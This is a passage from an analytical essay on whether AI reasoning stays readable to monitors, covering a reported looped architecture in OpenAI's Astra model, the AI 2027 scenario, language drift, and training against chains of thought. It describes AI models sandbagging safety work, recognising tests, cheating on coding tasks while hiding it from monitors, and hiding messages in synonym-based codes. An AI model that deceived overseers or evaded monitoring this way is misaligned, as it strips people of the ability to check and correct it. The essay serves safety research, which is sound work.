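Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote before Pachocki's reply that the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry, as Kahn reports. That overstated what companies had promised. But the 2025 position paper did ask for an explanation in the system card, and Astra's card doesn't mention the architecture in either the part that reports the fall in monitorability or the section on data and training. Adler's claim is easier to defend if he meant an informal norm, which a company can weaken without breaking any promise.

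Daniel Kokotajlo first responded with an expletive. After Pachocki's post, Kokotajlo thanked him for keeping the depth low, but said the industry was in something of a race to the bottom on monitorability, and that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't. He urged Pachocki to work for an industry-wide standard with careful technical specifications. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice the effective layers of GPT-4, but thought the risk of a slide towards many loops was very bad.

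Pachocki wanted to avoid the same race, and blamed the reporting for making it more likely. If rivals believed that OpenAI had already given up readable reasoning, they would have less incentive to keep their own models' reasoning readable. Korbak wrote that the day a leading company trained a large recurrent model would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era", but that it had not come. He evidently didn't count Astra as recurrent in the sense that worried him.

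These positions are closer than they looked in the first exchanges. Nearly everyone accepted that doubling a model's depth is tolerable and that a hundredfold increase would not be, but they disagreed about whether doubling makes the larger increase more likely. Pachocki's figure helps if it becomes a ceiling, because GPT-4 is a fixed reference point. It would quickly stop being a useful limit if each new model could double the depth of the previous one. Starting from 240 layers, three more doublings give 1,920 layers, or 9,600 operations, and the fourth passes the Aether threshold. In his post, Pachocki described OpenAI's present models and promised nothing about later ones. OpenAI comes closer to a promise in the system card, where it writes that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to check alignment, but it doesn't specify the limit.

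The decline continued with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, as saying that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring "in some tests". Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer on one set of professional tasks. This saves customers money, but if the reasoning is also shorter, monitors have less to read. Neither the improved evasion nor the shorter output shows that OpenAI added more loops.

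Other developers may be moving in the same direction. The Information ran a newsletter headline, *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*, but a headline is weak evidence. Google DeepMind has published DiffusionGemma, a model that revises whole passages of text in repeated rounds and carries vectors from round to round alongside the words. Redwood Research considers this a substantial increase in opaque serial depth. Google DeepMind researchers have argued that they can often work out what the vectors encode, but Redwood expects this to work less well in larger models.

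Outsiders can examine an open model like DiffusionGemma, but they don't know the depth of closed ones. Alexander points out that Anthropic could have built an ordinary model with 180 layers the day before, and nobody would have complained. A rule against loops alone would not apply to such a model, but a published figure for opaque serial depth would cover both looped and ordinary models.

### Astra and Agent-3

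Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, at first took the report as a sign that events were moving faster than in the scenario. After Pachocki's reply, he called it "great news" that the design seemed to add only a little opaque serial depth. Whether events are ahead of the scenario depends on whether the design counts as the same technology the scenario describes.

| | Agent-3 in *AI 2027* | GPT-6 Astra |
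|---|---|---|
| Date | Breakthrough in March 2027 | Press report and release in September 2026 |
| Where the vectors go | From one step of reasoning to the next | Back through some layers within the same token, in the standard form of the reported technique |
| Limit on unreadable computation | None from the design | At most twice the depth of GPT-4, according to Pachocki |
| Vector memory | Yes | Not part of the reported technique |
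| Written reasoning | Continues, but the vectors can carry the thinking | Continues, and hard tasks still seem to need it |
| Main attraction | Far more information passes between steps | More performance from a smaller, cheaper model |

The scenario forecast neuralese about 24 months after its publication, and Astra arrived after 17. But Astra lacks the features that let Agent-3 reason indefinitely without words. A plan like Agent-4's, which runs for weeks, would take far more than 1,200 operations, so a model with Astra's reported depth would have to write down most of the steps, openly or in disguise. The forecast had therefore not come true by September 2026.

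Astra weakens one objection to the forecast. Before September, sceptics could say that no recurrent design had worked in a leading model, but that is no longer a safe assumption. Astra does little to answer the objection about training costs, because looping within a token avoids the problem that makes latent chains slow to train. OpenAI may have chosen loops partly for that reason. If so, it looked for a way around the obstacle that *AI 2027* predicts developers will overcome, and found one that keeps the reasoning in text.

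The change also came about differently than in the scenario, where automated researchers make a breakthrough. Human researchers had publicly described recurrent depth in early 2025, and OpenAI reportedly adopted a limited form of it to make a model more efficient. This looks more like the gradual route to unreadable reasoning.

A model like Astra would come closer to Agent-3 if its developer shared activations between loops, as in Ouro's memory-saving method, and then put the model through a lot of reinforcement learning. It would also come closer if the developer started saving activations from one task to the next. Neither change would alter the number of loops per token.

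## Losing readable reasoning without recurrence

A developer could lose the ability to read its models' reasoning without looping layers or feeding back vectors. *AI 2027* suggests that artificial languages, or English reasoning trained to look nice, could replace neuralese in its story. Models might also learn to do so much in a single forward pass that they write little down. A full replacement for neuralese would have to support reasoning that is long, because Agent-4's plan takes weeks, and private, because OpenBrain's staff are looking for signs of it. It would also need high bandwidth, because Agent-4's copies share a lot of information in vectors.

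### Reasoning that a model never writes down

Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how much models can do without a chain of thought in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Their 2026 study, a joint project of Redwood Research, Aether and two fellowship programmes, covered 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5. The 43 sets of test questions included mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, tool use and safety-relevant skills such as hiding messages in text. Some questions needed a one-token answer, while others needed a longer text or several turns. Prompts and restrictions on the output format kept the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

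The team estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. The times came from measurements for some tests, small trials for others, and estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. The team then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, as METR does for models that can reason in text. As a second measure of task length, it used the fewest reasoning tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, used in a correct answer across eight attempts.

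GPT-5.5 reached a time horizon of about 3 minutes of human work and a token horizon of about 1,500 o3-mini tokens. The time horizon has doubled every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 167 to 691 days. The token horizon has doubled every 437 days. Leaving out any one model, or using only questions with measured human times, kept the time trend roughly the same.

Ward and colleagues extrapolate to about 7 minutes and 3,700 tokens by 2028. Working backwards from the start of that year gives figures for the main dates in *AI 2027*:

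| Date in the story | Event | Time horizon | Token horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | OpenBrain develops neuralese | 7 ÷ 2^(306/373) = 4.0 minutes | 3,700 ÷ 2^(306/437) = 2,300 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is scheming | 7 ÷ 2^(122/373) = 5.6 minutes | 3,700 ÷ 2^(122/437) = 3,000 |
| End of 2027 | People have probably lost their last chance to stay in control | 7 minutes | 3,700 |

These figures assume that research continues at its historical pace, but in the story it runs about 10 times as fast from June 2027. If silent reasoning also improved 10 times as fast from then on, the horizon would grow from 4.7 minutes in June to about 26 minutes in September. Without that speedup, but with the fast end of the confidence interval, a horizon of three minutes at the start of 2026 would double every 167 days and reach 37 minutes by September 2027. Both horizons are far shorter than a plan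 that takes weeks.

However, task length is a weak guide to planning. A person may spend three minutes working out something that a model remembers, and some of the test questions ask for facts. The horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds only 50% of the time. If a scheme needed ten judgments of that difficulty and failed after a single mistake, it would succeed about once in a thousand attempts.

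A model also can't form a long plan just by making many silent judgments. A hundred judgments that would each take a person five minutes amount to more than eight hours of human work, but because of the text bottleneck, the model can't build on its final conclusions without writing them down or working them out again.

But some deception needs very little planning. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to decide to collude with other copies. A model that already had hostile goals could make the same short decision in every session. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 could silently check whether each safety project threatened it, and do slightly worse work on those that did. It could also keep its excuses consistent by rereading the earlier ones in the text.

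Silent reasoning could therefore explain much of Agent-4's sandbagging. It would be much less useful for designing Agent-5, since Agent-4 has to solve new research problems to make its successor loyal, and each solution builds on earlier ones. The measured horizon is also a minimum, because reasoning models usually reason before answering and better prompts might improve their immediate answers. A model might also hide further steps inside an innocent-looking answer.

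### Written reasoning that drifts

Reinforcement learning often rewards a model only for the right answer, so the reward doesn't encourage it to keep its reasoning readable. The most famous result is a line from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", reported in a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* translates some of o3's other vocabulary. "Watchers" apparently means human overseers, "fudge" means sabotage, and "cunning" means getting around constraints. Other words seem to change meaning with context.

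*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) collects more examples. DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese, and METR found the phrase "Ear illusions" in the reasoning of GPT-5. The paper also includes a mild case from Anthropic's Claude models that a monitor would easily understand, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge changes to the code.

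The odd vocabulary of o3 is harder to follow, but not always impossible. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, points out that a monitor could flag "watchers" for a closer look if it had seen the word in other suspicious transcripts. But when he asked an older Claude model to explain one of the harder passages, it was confused. He adds that the researchers who published the o3 transcripts also couldn't identify the important words in many of them.

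Jose also gave 14 models difficult science questions and had another model grade how legible their reasoning was. Of the ten reasoning models, all except the six from Anthropic sometimes wrote illegible passages, usually late in the chain of thought, before returning to clear English for the answer. This made the problem seem widespread.

Part of that evidence has since failed to replicate. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a second run of the DeepSeek-R1 experiment with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and no transcript scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% instead of 36.6%, so the first host had probably set the model up badly. Jose accepted that this had contaminated his results and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The o3 transcripts came from a different study,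 so the correction doesn't affect them.

Jose's results for QwQ, another open reasoning model, may be more reliable, though he isn't confident of that. When he cut off the model's reasoning where it became illegible and made it answer, the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. The cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later, so the increase doesn't show that the illegible text was useful. He then compared 100 attempts at each question and found almost no relationship between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right (a correlation of 0.061). On this evidence, models don't reason better in drifted language.

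### Whether drift is inevitable

Sullivan and Koller argue that the problem will get worse at the frontier. They define language drift as the average divergence between the reasoning and answers that people would write and those that the model writes:

drift = average over prompts *x* of KL(human text given *x* ‖ model text given *x*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the distribution of the model's text matches that of human text, and grows when the model seldom writes what people often write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on fixed examples limits this drift, since the model has to keep imitating those examples, but that rewarding only correct answers does not. They also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing.

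The last proof is weaker than it sounds because its definition of drift includes getting better at the task. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model learns to write their correct solutions word for word, in the same proportions, but makes their mistakes less often. Everything the model writes is ordinary human English, but at 99% accuracy its drift is 0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) = 0.14. At 99.99% accuracy its drift is 0.60, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear.

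Sullivan and Koller reply that on tasks people usually get wrong, a model that kept writing human-style reasoning would have to give correct answers after bad arguments, so the words must have changed their meaning. But people occasionally solve many hard problems, and a model could learn to write those rare good arguments more often. The proof doesn't show how much readability a developer would have to give up in practice.

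Their experiments are more informative. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics, either with reinforcement learning or on written solutions. Three other small models were then used to predict each final answer from part of the reasoning, without the question. For Llama and Gemma, reinforcement learning made the reasoning harder to follow, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen it made almost no difference.

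Sullivan and Koller attribute this to how new the task was to each model. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning, which suggests that each copy's reasoning had changed in a different way. A developer might therefore be unable to use one copy to interpret another's reasoning. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, though, and none of their reasoning was as strange as o3's.

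Leading models aren't clearly moving towards gibberish. According to *On Thinkish*, o3 drifted the furthest from plain English, the GPT-5 models up to GPT-5.2 became progressively more legible, and Anthropic's and Google's models still reasoned mostly in plain English. OpenAI may have corrected the problem deliberately. If so, its models kept improving despite the correction, but it could have taught them to write reasoning that only looks clearer.

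In *AI 2027*, drift could give Agent-4 a long chain of reasoning and some privacy, because its copies could leave one another notes that OpenBrain's staff couldn't quickly read. But ordinary drift doesn't make each token carry much more information, and Agent-4 would still leave a written record of its plan, which staff might later learn to read.

A language that models used for efficiency would be more worrying than ordinary drift. Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment in which models, when prompted, compressed text into a form that people couldn't read but models could still use well. This result makes *AI 2027*'s artificial languages more plausible, although compressing a text is easier than inventing a language to reason in.

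### Training the text to look good

Developers could make a model's reasoning less honest by trying to make it look better. OpenAI demonstrated this in 2025 with a frontier reasoning model that learned to cheat on coding tasks by making unfinished work look finished. *On Thinkish* reports that a monitor caught about 60% of the most widespread cheating when it saw only the model's code, and 95% when it could also read the chain of thought. When the researchers then penalised the model for thoughts about cheating, it learned to leave those thoughts out and continued to cheat.

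The experiment is convincing because the researchers could check the code independently. The training would have looked like a success if they had judged it only by the model's written reasoning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that the same kind of concealment can appear without a penalty. On two sets of mathematics tasks, monitors became much less accurate even when training rewarded only task success. When training also rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the monitors' accuracy fell faster and further.

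An additional reward largely prevented the problem. It measured how much the reasoning reveals about the model's output beyond what the prompt reveals, so a vague or irrelevant chain of thought scored badly. This shows that reinforcement learning doesn't have to ruin monitoring. But the method rewards the text of the reasoning, which cautious developers try to avoid doing, and a stronger model might find a way to score well without being honest.

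In 2026 OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several released models, against its own policy. These included GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that OpenAI shared a draft of its analysis and changed it in response to Redwood's most important criticisms.

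Anthropic's mistakes affected a larger share of training. The company reported that its graders could see the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second such accident. According to a news summary on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic put the figure at 2.7% or more for the later models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and introduced controls meant to bring it below 0.1%.

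Redwood Research argues that a person checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. If each sample had an 8% chance of showing it, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. An earlier error at Anthropic affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Errors that rare need automated tests, such as changing only the reasoning in a transcript and checking whether the reward changes.

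Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning still leaves some indirect pressure on it. The same weights produce a model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to sound harmless can affect the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, mainly because of this kind of pressure rather than the accidents.

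Redwood expects training against the chain of thought to mostly affect reasoning that a model writes out of habit, not reasoning that it has to write to complete a task. In *AI 2027*, such training could remove the casual admissions that would alert OpenBrain's staff early on, such as a remark that a safety project is a threat. Agent-4 would still need to write down a long plan, and it would have to learn a code to hide the plan from staff.

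### Why hard tasks still require written reasoning

Models' ability to reason in text is growing faster than their ability to reason silently. Ward and colleagues estimate that the time horizon for silent reasoning, meaning the length of tasks models can do, doubles every 373 days. They compare this with METR's older figure of 182 days for software tasks done with a chain of thought. At those rates, the ratio between the two horizons doubles about every 355 days. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for a model it tested in March 2026, which is at least 320 times GPT-5.5's 3 minutes of silent reasoning, although the tasks and models were different. A model that stopped reasoning in text would lose most of its ability to do long tasks.

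Disguising the text is also difficult. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to train a small model to solve mathematics problems with reasoning that didn't look like mathematics. At first the model sometimes got past the monitor that checked its reasoning. After the experimenter strengthened the monitor, the model didn't produce reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion generated tokens. A larger model might succeed, but the result suggests that models don't easily learn a working code through training.

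OpenAI found that models' control over their written reasoning declined with more post-training and with longer thinking, both of which developers use to make models better at hard tasks. This finding is less reassuring now that Astra has shown much higher control, but Astra still seems to need its chain of thought on hard tasks.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues which found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require a chain of thought. It qualifies this finding with its own experiments on school mathematics, in which models often reached correct answers after invalid working, especially on harder problems. Nothing in the experiments encouraged the models to hide anything. A model can need its written steps even when they are not a correct derivation, so a monitor may read all of them and still misunderstand how the model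 reached its answer.

A model's deception can also require much less reasoning than its work. Agent-4 might need 50,000 tokens to design an experiment but none to decide to leave out the most revealing measurement. The text bottleneck would expose the design, but the decision might never appear in the text. The bottleneck protects best against plots that are themselves hard to work out, such as creating an Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

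### How the substitutes compare with neuralese

| | Length of hidden reasoning | Privacy | Bandwidth | What it could supply in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralese | No limit from the design | High, unless tools can decode the vectors | High | The whole concealed plan |
| Silent reasoning | Minutes of human work at a time | High | Lower-layer results only; final conclusions need text | Holding back on particular projects and recognising tests |
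| Drifted language | No limit from the design | Partial, and the record remains | That of ordinary tokens | Shared notes that staff can't quickly read |
| Text that training has made to look good | Short, unless the model learns a code | High for thoughts it can leave out | Low | Missing warning signs and reassured leaders |

A code hidden in ordinary English would come closest to replacing neuralese, but it would be slow. If a model hid one bit in every ten tokens, for example by choosing between two synonyms, a text of 100,000 tokens would carry 10,000 hidden bits. A single vector of 8,192 numbers would carry nearly as much with just one usable bit per number. The copies of Agent-4 could use such a code to agree on a few important decisions, but they could hardly share a decade's worth of experience in two months.

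Agent-4 might also combine these substitutes, making short decisions without written reasoning, recording the important ones in a private vocabulary, and writing the rest of its reasoning in a reassuring style learned in training. That could be enough for the early sandbagging and perhaps for some coordination between copies. OpenBrain could still disrupt the notes by having another model paraphrase them, as it does in the slowdown ending. It would not first have to prove that the notes contained a plot.
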